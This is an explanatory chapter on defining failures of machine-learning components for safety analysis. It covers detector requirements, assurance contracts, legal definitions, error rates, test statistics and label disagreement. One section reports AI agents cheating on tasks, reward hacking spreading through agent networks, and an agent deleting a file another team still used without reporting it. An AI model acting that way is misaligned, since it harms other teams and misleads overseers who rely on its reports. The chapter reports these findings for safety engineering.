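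A detector can meet its requirements and still leave the car in danger if those requirements rest on wrong assumptions. Suppose a car travels at 90 kilometers an hour, or 25 meters a second, on packed snow that lets it slow down by 3 meters per second every second. It needs 25² / (2 × 3), or about 104 meters, to stop. If the detector finds the sign at 80 meters and in every frame after that, it satisfies SR1, but the car passes the sign at about 43 kilometers an hour. Hawkins tells engineers to allow for bad roads when they choose the distance. If they underestimate how bad the roads get, testing the detector against SR1 won't reveal the mistake.

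The developers also have to turn the requirements into something they can measure on a test set. Hawkins uses mean average precision (mAP), a score between 0 and 1 that combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit. The detector must score at least 0.90. Because mAP measures fit by IoU rather than in meters, Hawkins asks the team to calculate distances from the images and show that a box poor enough to violate the mAP requirement also violates SR3. This only shows that the score is no stricter than SR3. For safety, the team needs to show the converse, that a box more than 1.2 meters off counts against the score.

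### Assumptions and guarantees

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives requirements of this kind a general form. Instead of listing the correct output for every input, he states a contract:

∀ i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

The contract is that for every possible input i, if the assumptions A hold for i, then the output M(i) must satisfy the guarantee G. For the stop-sign detector, i is a camera frame. A(i) might be "a stop sign stands on the planned path within 80 meters, and the car can stop within 80 meters". G(i, M(i)) might be "the output includes a stop sign within 1.2 meters of the true position". A car that can't stop within 80 meters on packed snow falls outside A, so the contract makes it explicit that someone else has to handle that case, perhaps by making the car slow down in snow.

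M is the whole machine-learning system, including any processing after the trained model. If the model detects a stop sign in the sky and a plausibility check discards the detection, the model has made an error but the contract still holds. Burton counts an error as a safety-related failure only if later processing does not sufficiently compensate for it and it can lead to an unsafe action. Avižienis and colleagues similarly distinguish an error inside a system from a failure of its service.

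Burton's guarantees can concern the task itself, such as which objects to find and at what distance, or how accurate the outputs must be. They can also require robustness to small changes, or confidence values that match accuracy, so that about 80 percent of detections with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. To turn "detect a pedestrian in the road" into a guarantee, a team has to define what counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how well hidden the person may be, and how many misses in a row are acceptable.

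The contract as written allows no exceptions. Burton accepts that nobody can prove that a realistic system meets it for every input, so he adds a minimum probability that the guarantee holds when the assumptions do. The 95 percent in SR1 is one such minimum.

Whenever the assumptions A are false, the contract holds whatever the system does. A team could therefore make any detector compliant by assuming clear weather, clean signs and empty roads. Burton says the safety case also needs an argument that the assumptions are valid and stay valid during operation.

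The contract, too, needs another reference. Checking G on a frame requires knowing whether a stop sign was there and where it stood. A surveyor can measure the sign's position, but people must still judge whether a half-hidden figure counts as a pedestrian, and their answers enter the contract as labels.

### Legal definitions

Regulators often judge a product by what its maker said it was for. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to report certain medical device malfunctions. It defines a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications "or otherwise perform as intended". The specifications include all claims in the device's labeling, and the intended performance is the use for which the company labels or markets the device.

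The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. This is the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Act includes malfunctions in its definition of a serious incident but does not define "malfunction".

Suppose a program is labeled as finding 90 percent of strokes on brain scans. If it finds only 80 percent, it does not meet its specifications, and the FDA definition of a malfunction clearly applies. A single missed stroke is compatible with the labeling, so whether it is a malfunction depends on the words "otherwise perform as intended". The program was supposed to find strokes and missed this patient's, but the company could reply that it never intended the program to find all of them.

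A definition that relies on the maker's words gives the wrong answer when the maker describes the product too narrowly. If the instructions restrict the program to adults and a hospital uses it on a 15-year-old, a missed stroke is outside the intended purpose, although the consequences for the patient are the same. Both definitions partly limit this problem because they take marketing into account. A company that advertises the program for patients of any age can't rely solely on narrower wording in the manual.

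### Behavior specifications for language models

Some language model developers publish a document, called a model spec or a constitution, that describes how their models should behave. A reply deviates if it violates one of the document's principles. The principles are in ordinary language, so a person or another model has to judge each reply. The document works as a reference only if different judges usually reach the same verdict.

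*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested this with requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user about to present to the board wants a paragraph stating, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50 percent on IT costs. Five OpenAI models answered such requests, and three models from different companies judged the replies against OpenAI's spec. Each pair of judges agreed on about 70 percent of the verdicts. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42.

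Many of the disagreements arose because judges read the same principle differently. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. Judges may disagree about whether a principle applies, or they may agree that it applies but disagree about which reply it favors.

People do not always agree either. In *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian test based on professional codes of ethics, three people judged whether texts violated the codes, and all three gave the same verdict on 75 percent of the items. Kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree. On the test's scale for task quality, where one label made up 98.2 percent of the ratings, kappa was 0.000 even though the pair of raters who agreed least still agreed on 94.9 percent of the items. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and when nearly every rating is the same,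 chance alone produces nearly complete agreement.

Other results are much more favorable. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a model given the constitution matched 98.3 percent of the reference answers. This is good evidence that the constitution settles most of the questions in that test, but it doesn't show that people would agree with each other, because each human reviewer judged a different set of 20 items. Zhang and colleagues used different questions and deliberately looked for conflicts between values, so their 70 percent probably understates agreement on everyday requests.

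More detailed documents seem to reduce disagreement. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that a separate, structured definition for each category, together with a panel of AI judges, reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57. Human annotators followed the same text less closely and tended to replace its rules with intuition. Most remaining disagreements were about cases where more than one provision applied. But judges who share a bias will agree with each other even when they are wrong. *SpecEval* (2025) found that two of its AI judges gave slightly higher scores to their own outputs under their own company's specification.

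Even if everyone agreed on what the text meant, some verdicts could still be unreasonable. Zhang and colleagues found principles in OpenAI's spec that contradict each other in some situations, so any reply violates one of them. Replacing the model would not fix this, because the fault is in the document. In other cases, the models gave very different replies and all of them passed.

The judging rule also directly affects the occurrence rating. On the requests where the OpenAI models' replies differed most, all five models failed to comply in 9.7 percent of cases if a majority of the judges had to object to a reply, and in 49.4 percent if one objection was enough. A worksheet row such as "reply violates the spec" therefore needs to include who judges the replies and how many judges have to object.

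## One wrong output or a rate of wrong outputs

Even when everyone agrees which outputs are wrong, an analyst has to decide how many of them make a failure. On one view, every wrong output is a failure. On the other, trained models always make some errors, so a model fails only when its error rate exceeds a limit. A detector that misses 60 pedestrians in ten million encounters has failed 60 times on the first view and perhaps not at all on the second.

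### Every wrong output as a failure

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki took the first view in 2017 when they treated incorrect output as a network's only type of failure. This view also fits Avižienis and colleagues' account of failure as a departure from correct service. If a detector's service is to report the pedestrians in each image, it fails whenever it misses one.

This view makes each case easy to judge, because a tester needs only one image, the model's output and a reference. It also suits accident investigators, who start from a single event.

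If a single wrong output counts as a failure, even a good detector fails often. A detector that is right on 99.9 percent of frames gets 108 wrong out of the 108,000 that a camera takes in an hour. These errors usually have no consequences, because the detector finds the object again in the next frame. A much worse detector also fails under this definition, and an analyst can only tell the two apart by counting their errors, which means using a rate.

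### Errors as a normal part of operation

*Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter by the computer scientist Christian Kästner, advises engineers to treat a trained model as an unreliable component that may be wrong at any time, for reasons they do not know. Engineers can find and fix some causes of error, such as a reliance on the background that leads a model to mistake a dog in snow for a wolf or fail to recognize a cow on a beach. But Kästner expects other errors to remain however many causes they fix.

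One of the chapter's examples is a driverless train that uses a model to detect obstacles on the track. Its designers should assume the model will eventually miss one. They can fence off the track, install platform doors that open only when a train is in the station, and put pressure sensors in the train doors in case the vision model overlooks a trapped passenger. The train can then be safe even though the model is sometimes wrong.

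Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, draw a sharper distinction between an error, which is a wrong answer, and a failure, which completely ends the component's ability to perform its function as required. They argue that errors will always remain because a trained model generalizes from examples to cases that nobody has labeled, and this can produce a false conclusion even when the examples are true.

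They therefore want developers to run controlled experiments to estimate the probability of an error, and to use that probability in the safety analysis of the whole system. The result must not exceed the tolerable hazard rate, a limit on how often a particular dangerous situation may arise. If it does, the developers collect more data, retrain the model and repeat the estimate.

To be cautious, Kaindl and Kramer do not want to rely on the measured error alone. They add a margin from learning theory, which has this general form:

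true error ≤ measured error on the training data + margin

The inequality holds with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, and the margin depends on the amount of training data and the complexity of the model. If a model gets 2 percent of its training data wrong and the margin is 3 percentage points, the developers plan for an error rate of 5 percent. For deep networks, this was still a goal in 2020. Kaindl and Kramer report that even an improved bound was orders of magnitude away from the measured error, although ranking models by either one gave a similar order. They suggest that such bounds could already help developers choose between models.

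Their distinction also leaves open how many errors amount to a failure. They say only that developers have to work out a probability of failure from the probability of error. "Complete" is also a stricter condition than FMEA normally uses, since a worksheet lists partial losses of function too. A detector that misses half of all pedestrians has not completely lost its ability, but nobody would leave it in a car. Somebody has to decide where, between a few errors and a complete loss, failure begins.

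### One fatal error within the limit

Suppose a carmaker allows its detector to miss one pedestrian in 100,000 encounters. In a year, its cars encounter ten million pedestrians, so the limit is 100 misses. The detector misses 60. In 59 of those cases the pedestrian is on the sidewalk and nothing happens, but in the other the car hits and kills someone.

On the first view, the detector failed, and most people would say so about the fatal case. But this view also counts the other 59 misses as failures, and it gives the carmaker no reason to prefer this detector to one that misses 6,000 pedestrians. On the second view, the detector did not fail, because its 60 misses are below the limit of 100. An investigator who used only the second view would have to report that someone died although every component worked. The airbag that opened over a pothole had also met its requirements.

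The relay K2 suggests a way to combine the two views. Suppose its maker promises that no more than one operation in 10,000 will end with the contacts stuck. A plant operates such relays 20,000 times, and one welds shut and ruptures a tank. The promise held, since it allowed two such events, but any engineer would say the relay failed. In the worksheet, the stuck contacts are the failure mode, and their frequency goes into the occurrence rating. The fatal miss can have a row in the same way, with 60 misses in ten million encounters as evidence for its occurrence rating. The limit of 100 then determines whether the team has to act on the row, but doesn't affect whether the detector failed that day.

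K2's welded contacts stay welded until someone replaces the relay, but the detector may find the next pedestrian a second later. By Kaindl and Kramer's distinction, the detector made an error but kept its ability to detect pedestrians. When the relay's contacts weld, it both fails to perform its function and loses the ability to perform it. Engineers therefore rarely need to say which of the two they mean by "failure" of a relay, but they do need to say so for a trained model.

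### Errors that no model could avoid

Some images do not contain enough information for any model to get them right. Suppose a distant speed-limit sign appears as a smudge that could be a 60 or an 80. Of every 100 signs that produce exactly this smudge, the limit is 80 on 70 of them and 60 on the other 30. A deterministic model has to give the same answer for all 100, because the input is the same. Its best answer is "80", which is wrong 30 times.

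In general, the best possible classifier picks the most probable class for each input, so the chance that it is wrong is 1 minus the probability of that class. The average over all inputs is the irreducible error, which statisticians call the Bayes error:

irreducible error = E[1 − maxₖ P(Y = k | X)]

Here X is the input, Y is the correct class, k runs through the possible classes, and E is the average over the inputs the model receives. If 2 percent of the images contain the smudge and the rest are unambiguous, the irreducible error is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006, so even the best possible model would misclassify about 6 images in 1,000.

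A single error therefore need not show that the model has a defect. If the smudge turns out to be a 60, the best possible model would have made the same mistake. Changing the model's answer to "60" would correct the output for 30 of the 100 signs and make it wrong for the other 70. This is a serious objection to treating every error as proof of a bad model, but it does not excuse an error on a sharp image of a clean sign. It is also hard to apply because nobody knows the class probabilities. Developers cannot count how often a given image shows a 60, since two real images are almost never identical.

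Irreducible error also depends on which input the model receives. The smudge becomes a readable number as the car gets closer, and a better camera or a map of speed limits would also help the model identify the limit. No rule based on acceleration alone could have distinguished the airbag controller's pothole from an accident, but Spanfelner and colleagues counted the case as a functional insufficiency. An error that no model could have avoided with the input it received can therefore reveal a defect in the system, such as a missing sensor.

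A model that makes more errors can be safer than one that makes fewer, so a team that limits only the overall error rate can end up favoring the more dangerous model. Suppose that reporting 80 where the limit is 60 does ten times as much harm as reporting 60 where the limit is 80. For the 100 smudged signs, answering "80" causes 30 × 10 = 300 units of harm, and answering "60" causes 70 × 1 = 70. The second answer is wrong more than twice as often but does less than a quarter of the harm.

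### How a deterministic model can have an error rate

Kästner points out that most trained models are deterministic, so the chance of an error on a given image is either 0 or 1. It may then seem odd to say that a model has a 3 percent chance of being wrong.

The randomness comes from the inputs. Suppose a printed phone book lists 1,000 people and gives the wrong number for 30 of them. The book never changes, but someone who picks a name at random has a 3 percent chance of getting a wrong number. Similarly, a model's weights determine which images it gets wrong. Its error rate is the probability that it receives one of those images, so the rate can change when the mix of images changes, even if the weights stay the same.

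Kästner nevertheless calls it "a dangerous path" to treat a model's mistakes as random. A train's steel axles break largely independently of each other, so if each of two axles has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking, the chance that both break is about 1 in a million. But two copies of the same detector make the same mistake when given the same image, so the second copy adds no protection. Even models trained separately on the same data tend to make similar mistakes.

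An attacker who knows which images confuse a model can choose those as inputs and make it mostly wrong, even if it was right on 99.99 percent of the test images. Even without an attacker, a train's obstacle detector could have the same average accuracy and still miss every wheelchair user. Kästner advises designers to expect mistakes without relying on any forecast of how often they will happen. An FMEA team's occurrence rating will therefore often be the least reliable number in the row, and a severe effect may justify a safeguard even when the measured rate is low.

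### Burton's acceptance condition

Burton makes the dependence on inputs explicit when he turns his contract, with its assumptions A and guarantee G, into a condition for acceptable safety:

(Σ P(i) over all i for which A(i) and G(i, M(i)) hold) / (Σ P(i) over all i for which A(i) holds) ≥ AC

P(i) is the probability of meeting input i in operation, M(i) is the system's output, and AC is the acceptance criterion. The left side is the probability that the guarantee holds, given that the assumptions hold. If AC is 0.95, the guarantee may fail for at most 5 percent of the inputs that satisfy the assumptions, weighted by how often they occur.

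Nobody can fully describe P for anything as complex as road traffic. Burton therefore uses a measured failure rate in its place:

λ = (number of tested inputs for which A holds and G does not) / (number of tested inputs for which A holds)

The system passes if 1 − λ is greater than AC. This formula gives every tested input the same weight, so the result is right only if the test set has the same mix of inputs as the road.

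Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of signs by day and 10 percent at night, and the team allows it to miss 5 percent overall.

| Where the images come from | Share taken at night | Signs missed | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set with equal numbers of day and night images | 50% | 5.5% | No |
| Car used mainly for daytime errands | 10% | 1.9% | Yes |
| Delivery van that works mostly at night | 70% | 7.3% | No |

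The detector is the same in all three rows. A team that tested it on images from the first car would also approve it for the van, unless the team knew that the mix of inputs was different. In this example, the team could weight the two rates by the share of night driving. With real traffic, the rate also depends on circumstances that nobody has listed, so Burton regards every measured rate as an approximation. He wants test inputs to reflect the expected traffic but also include rare and difficult cases, and he wants teams to study what causes the errors as well as how often they occur.

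### What a test without failures can show

Even with the right mix of inputs, a small test cannot show that a model's failure rate is very low. Burton makes the general point that a lower target rate requires a more precise estimate. The calculation is simplest for a test with no failures.

Let p be the true probability of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

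1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n

After 100 trials without a failure, the team can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 percent. After 1,000 such trials, the bound is 0.3 percent. Supporting a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. A team that saw no misses in a few hundred images and wrote "0 percent" in its worksheet would be claiming far more than the test showed.

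If one trial fails, the bound rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the team needs about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to support a limit of 1 in 1,000. On the rate view, one error means a longer test. If every wrong output counts as a failure, that output remains a failure however many later trials succeed, although those successes do affect how often the team expects it to happen again.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Successive frames from a moving car show almost the same scene, so a thousand of them contain much less information than a thousand separate photographs.

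### Two hundred missed frames

A team tests a stop-sign detector on 100 approaches of 40 frames, each to a different sign. The detector misses the sign in 200 of the 4,000 frames, or 5 percent. Two very different detectors could produce this result. Detector A misses two frames on every approach. Detector B detects 95 of the signs in every frame and never detects the other five, which also makes 5 × 40 = 200 missed frames.

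| What counts as a failure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| One missed frame | 200 failures | 200 failures |
| More than 5 percent of all frames missed | No failure | No failure |
| A sign missed in every frame of an approach | No failure | 5 failures |

With Detector A, the car has 38 frames in which to notice each stop sign, but with Detector B it drives through five junctions without detecting the sign at all. Counting single errors or limiting their overall rate does not distinguish between the two detectors, but the stop-sign requirement derived from the surrounding vehicle does, provided the team applies its 95 percent figure to each approach separately.

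If each frame had an independent 5 percent chance of a miss, the probability of missing a particular sign 40 times in a row would be 0.05⁴⁰, which is less than 1 in 10⁵². Detector B's errors must have something in common. The five signs may be faded or hidden behind branches, and the team should look at them before running more tests. Detector A's errors are also too regular to be independent. If they were independent, about 13 of the 100 approaches would have no misses.

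Suppose instead that the detector had missed no frames. If the team treated the 4,000 frames as independent, it would get an upper bound of 3/4,000, or 0.075 percent of frames. If it treated each approach as one trial, the upper bound would be about 3 percent of approaches. The second bound is 40 times as high, but it is the relevant one for a detector that misses some signs for the whole approach.

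### Patterns over a sequence of frames

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, take a middle position, in which some combinations of errors count and others do not. They use three definitions:

- A misperception is a frame in which the output differs from the correct one. If T(x) is the correct output for input x and C(x) is the component's output, the component misperceives x when C(x) ≠ T(x).
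- A misperception pattern picks out a set of drives that all contain misperceptions, where a drive is a sequence of snapshots of the car and its surroundings. One such pattern contains the drives in which the detector misses a vehicle within 20 meters in at least 30 percent of the frames.
- A hazardous misperception pattern combines such a pattern with a situation in which it would lead to a crash. For example, a car is waiting to turn left, and its detector repeatedly misses an oncoming car.

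They apply the definitions to a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 kilometers an hour. Its detector works with data from a laser scanner and processes ten frames a second. Salay and colleagues calculate how many misses it takes to cause a crash:

1. A tracking program remembers the stopped vehicle and drops it only after the detector has missed it in nine frames in a row.
2. In the worst case, the car then speeds up instead of braking. Physical calculations and simulations show that 0.48 seconds of this is enough to make a crash unavoidable, if it starts 19.65 meters from the stopped vehicle.
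3. At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds corresponds to five frames.
4. The detector therefore has to miss the vehicle in at least 9 + 5 = 14 frames.

If every wrong output counts as a failure, 13 misses are 13 failures, but they do not form a hazardous pattern. Fourteen or more misses may also be harmless. For example, if the detector misses the vehicle for nine frames, finds it again and later misses it for another nine, the car still stops in time. Salay and colleagues cautiously treat every approach with 14 or more misses as if it ended in a crash.

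In ordinary scenes, the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2 percent of 1,479 test frames. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If misses are independent and each has probability p, the probability of a hazardous pattern is at most

Σ (from l = 14 to 55) C(55, l) × pˡ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ˡ

where C(55, l) is the number of ways to choose l frames out of 55. With p = 0.052, this comes to about 6 in 10 million approaches. A miss rate that sounds alarming for a single frame can therefore be compatible with a very low probability of a crash.

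Salay and colleagues' estimate is much higher, about 1 in 10,000 approaches, because they allow for the limited size of the test. They raise the miss rate from 5.2 to 6.7 percent for ordinary scenes, and from 4.5 to 11 percent for crowded scenes, which have more than ten objects within 40 meters. The second increase is larger because only 67 test frames showed such scenes. Crowded scenes make up at most about 4 percent of the total but account for almost 90 percent of the estimated risk, even though the detector did slightly better on them in the test. Collecting more images of crowded scenes might therefore reduce the estimate more than improving the detector would.

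The estimate's weak point is its assumption that misses are independent from frame to frame. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this suits typical cars, but that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in 1,000 went undetected in every frame, the average miss rate per frame would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, but one approach in 1,000 would contain a hazardous pattern of misses, ten times their estimate. They say that unusual cars need a separate formula.

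Burton also suggests judging sequences. His example of an acceptance criterion for a pedestrian detector is that, in any sequence of N images, it must find each nearby pedestrian often enough and accurately enough to avoid a collision. Developers have to choose N and the other limits. He notes that later processing can filter out scattered errors more easily than consecutive ones.

A pattern such as "misses the stopped car ahead in at least 14 frames of one approach" makes a good worksheet entry because a tester can count the misses and the pattern is serious enough to have its own severity rating. The threshold of 14 comes from the rest of the car, just as K2's 60 seconds came from the tank, so the entry has to change when the rest of the car does. If the tracking program dropped a vehicle after four misses instead of nine, nine missed frames would be enough to cause a crash, even with the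 same detector.

This comes close to defining a failure mode by its effect, which Campean and colleagues advise against. Salay and colleagues do choose the patterns by their effects, but once they have settled on 14 frames, a tester can count the misses without knowing whether a crash followed.

Because no team can be sure it has listed every hazardous pattern, Salay and colleagues divide the permitted crash probability among the known patterns and reserve some for patterns the team has not thought of. They suggest estimating this reserve from a US list of situations that lead to crashes, which covers 99.4 percent of reported crashes involving light vehicles. The remaining 0.6 percent is a reasonable starting point only if automated cars crash in the same kinds of situations as human drivers do, which is doubtful for a car that cannot detect a particular kind of vehicle.

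### A rate that depends on the chosen scenarios

The same problem arises with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. In December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, listed how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, the share of runs in which the agent cheated was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

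An average of 8.0 percent can describe very different agents. Suppose one agent cheats in 8 percent of the runs of every scenario, while another cheats in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23, which also averages 8 percent (2/25). If the testers removed those two scenarios, the second agent's rate would fall to zero. If they added two more of the same kind, it would rise to about 15 percent (4/27). The first agent's rate would probably stay close to 8 percent in both cases. The two agents are like Detectors A and B, and a company that wants to use one of them needs the results for each scenario.

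Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the statistical uncertainty is also large. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 4.1 percent, with a range from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The article describes the rates as shares of scenarios, but Gray Swan counts runs. One scenario out of 25 is 4 percent, so the reported rate of 0.8 percent cannot be a share of scenarios.

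A low rate does not make each case of cheating less harmful. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. An FMEA team would give that failure its own row, however rarely it happened.

An agent's rate of wrong outputs can also depend on what other agents have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44 percent for agents with a cheating neighbor and 2 percent for the others. If a team tested such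 a network once and saw no cheating, it could not count the result as 256 independent trials and claim a rate below 3/256, or about 1.2 percent, because one early cheat might have led many other agents to cheat.

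## Cases with no agreed right answer

A team measures how often a model is wrong by comparing its outputs with the ground truth, the answers the test treats as correct. People usually supply these answers as labels, so an output that differs from its label is not always wrong. The table distinguishes four situations in which an output and its label can differ.

| Situation | Example | What has failed |
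|---|---|---|
| The label is a mistake | A labeler clicks "yield" for a clean stop sign, and the model outputs "stop" | The data |
| The input lacks the information | The label for the smudged speed-limit sign is "60" because the road register lists 60, and the model outputs "80" | Neither the model nor the label, though the car may need a better camera |
| Competent judges disagree | Some labelers think a man at the curb is about to cross, and others think he is waiting for a bus | Neither, as long as some competent judges would defend the model's answer |
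| The categories overlap | A woman stands astride a bicycle. The label is "pedestrian", and the model outputs "cyclist" | The data, because the list of categories forces a choice between two acceptable answers |

Each situation needs a different remedy, and retraining the model on the same labels would not fix any of them. The stop sign example also shows that labeling mistakes can hide model errors. If a second model had output "yield", the test would have counted its mistake as a success.

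### How often the label is at fault

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for wrong labels in ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged labels that looked implausible given a trained model's probabilities. Five paid online workers examined each flagged item, or a sample of them in the largest collections, and chose between the given label, the algorithm's suggestion, both and neither. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers backed it. By this measure, an average of at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong across the ten collections, with rates ranging from 0.15 percent for the handwritten digits of MNIST to about 10 percent for a collection of quick sketches.

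For ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the workers rejected 2,916 of 50,000 labels:

| What most of the five workers saw | Images |
|---|---|
| The algorithm's suggestion instead of the given label | 1,428 |
| Both | 597 |
| Neither | 293 |
| No majority for any answer | 598 |

Only the 1,428 images in the top row are clear label mistakes with an agreed correction. Where workers saw both labels, the categories may overlap or the photograph may show two objects. Where they reached no majority, they may have disagreed or had too little information. Some of the 293 may show things that ImageNet has no category for, which is a separate problem. A headline figure of 5.8 percent "label errors" combines these cases, which an analyst needs to distinguish.

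Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models that Northcutt and colleagues tested. On the mislabeled images, however, larger models matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. A large model can apparently learn the labelers' habits, including their mistaken ones, and get a higher test score as a result.

*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examines 676 apparent mistakes that one of the best models of the time made on 20,000 ImageNet photographs. Earlier researchers had already accepted more than one label for these photographs where appropriate. Five of Vasudevan and Caine's team reviewed the apparent mistakes, discussed the new cases on which they were not unanimous, and then voted. They found that in 298 cases the model was right, the answer was unclear, or the label was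 at fault, and they still counted the other 378 as mistakes.

In one photograph labeled "bee", the model answered "fly", and the insect was a bee-fly, which is a kind of fly. In another, labeled "dough", the model answered "bagel" for an unbaked bagel. The panel merged categories that overlapped almost completely, such as "missile" and "projectile missile". The model called one yellow car a taxi, though it had no obvious sign of being one. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up what its taxis looked like, and found that the model was right.

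Vasudevan and colleagues also found that 797 ImageNet test images had exact copies in the training set, always with a different label. Some of these test images, which matched 331 training copies, had a full list of acceptable labels. For 219 of those copies (66 percent), the training label was also acceptable, so both labels were right.

### Photographs of skin

Doctors who diagnose a skin condition from photographs cannot touch the skin, ask questions or order a test. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied a collection of cases for which several dermatologists had each ranked the conditions they thought likely, from a list of 419. Earlier researchers had turned the rankings for each case into a single label. They gave a condition 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second and 1/3 for each third, and used the condition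 with the most points as the ground truth.

In one case, six dermatologists were mostly split between hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. If tied conditions each get full points, hemangioma has 3.5 points and melanoma 3.33, so the label is "hemangioma". One of the six ranked hemangioma first and melanoma second. If that doctor had swapped them, the label would have been "melanoma".

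Stutz and colleagues replace the single label with many simulated ones. They treat the doctors' rankings as limited evidence about which conditions are plausible, draw a thousand versions of the label that fit this evidence, and check how often the same condition comes first. They also vary how much they trust the doctors, since nobody knows the right level. At a medium level of trust, the leading condition was noticeably uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases. A model's measured accuracy could vary by up to 4 percent depending on which version was used as the ground truth, enough to change which of two similar models a team picks.

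For the case above, Model A listed three possible conditions but left out melanoma, while Model B included it. Both lists contain hemangioma, so both models are right if "hemangioma" is the only accepted answer. In the simulations, Model A's list contained the leading condition 70 percent of the time and Model B's 100 percent.

Annotators may disagree because some are careless or inexperienced, which better training and more annotators can help with. They may also disagree because the photographs don't contain the necessary information, which no number of annotators can supply. Stutz and colleagues point out that the votes alone rarely show which cause is responsible. They asked two dermatologists to review some of the most uncertain cases, and the two attributed most of the disagreement to missing information and very little to annotators' mistakes. This exercise was small and informal,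 but *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* found something similar. Dermatologists' agreement with the label had a kappa of 0.61 on control images but 0.08 on images that classifiers consistently got wrong. Their agreement with each other also fell, from 0.456 to 0.275, so a model's error on such an image is weak evidence of a defect in the model.

### Six annotators against four

Suppose ten annotators look at the woman astride the bicycle. Six choose "pedestrian" and four choose "cyclist". A team tests three models on the image:

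- Model P gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.99.
- Model Q gives "cyclist" 0.55 and "pedestrian" 0.45.
- Model R gives "cyclist" 0.99.

Models Q and R therefore both give the minority answer. The team can score them in at least four ways:

| Method | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the majority label | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Chance of agreeing with a random annotator | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
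| Answer in the acceptable set (given by at least three of ten) | Right | Right | Right |
| Distance from the annotators' distribution (0 is best) | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.59 |

Taking the majority label is the simplest method, but it treats a six-to-four split like a unanimous vote. The result also depends on who happened to be on the panel. If 60 percent of all competent annotators would choose "pedestrian", a new panel of ten would have a majority for "cyclist" about 17 percent of the time and a tie 20 percent of the time. A panel of three would choose "cyclist" 35 percent of the time.

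**Agreement with a random annotator.** No single answer can score more than 0.6 on this image, because four of the ten annotators disagree with "pedestrian". If every image in a test split this way, 0.6 would be a perfect result, and a team that expected 0.95 would reject the best possible model. The team can compare the score with how often the annotators agree with each other. Of the 45 pairs of annotators, 21 agree, or 47 percent. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) cites a rule from 1997 that a good algorithm should agree with experts at least as well as they agree among themselves. Models Q and R fall short on this image, at 0.4, but the rule makes more sense as an average over a whole test. The rule is also easy to satisfy when the experts hardly agree.

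Comparing a model with individual annotators requires several annotators per case, which can leave few usable cases. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compares models with individual dermatologists and requires three complete opinions per case. Only 78 of the 716 cases with three reviews were usable. The dermatologists had been less confident about these 78 than about the 240 cases that the study excluded in its last step, so the results may not apply to easier cases.

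A set of acceptable answers works well when categories overlap, because both answers are right. But the result depends on how many annotators must support an answer. If the threshold is half, "cyclist" is no longer acceptable, and Models Q and R are wrong again. This method also scores the two models the same, even though R was nearly certain and Q was unsure.

**Distribution of answers.** The team compares the model's probabilities with the annotators' shares. The distance in the table is half the sum of the absolute differences, so for Model Q it is (|0.45 − 0.6| + |0.55 − 0.4|) / 2 = 0.15. Model Q does best because it is about as unsure as the annotators, even though its top answer is the less popular one. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) warns that using a single majority label will penalize this kind of model. The method doesn't work for a component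 that outputs only one answer. The car also has to act despite the uncertainty, so being suitably unsure is useful only if the rest of the car responds to it, for instance by leaving enough room for either a pedestrian or a cyclist.

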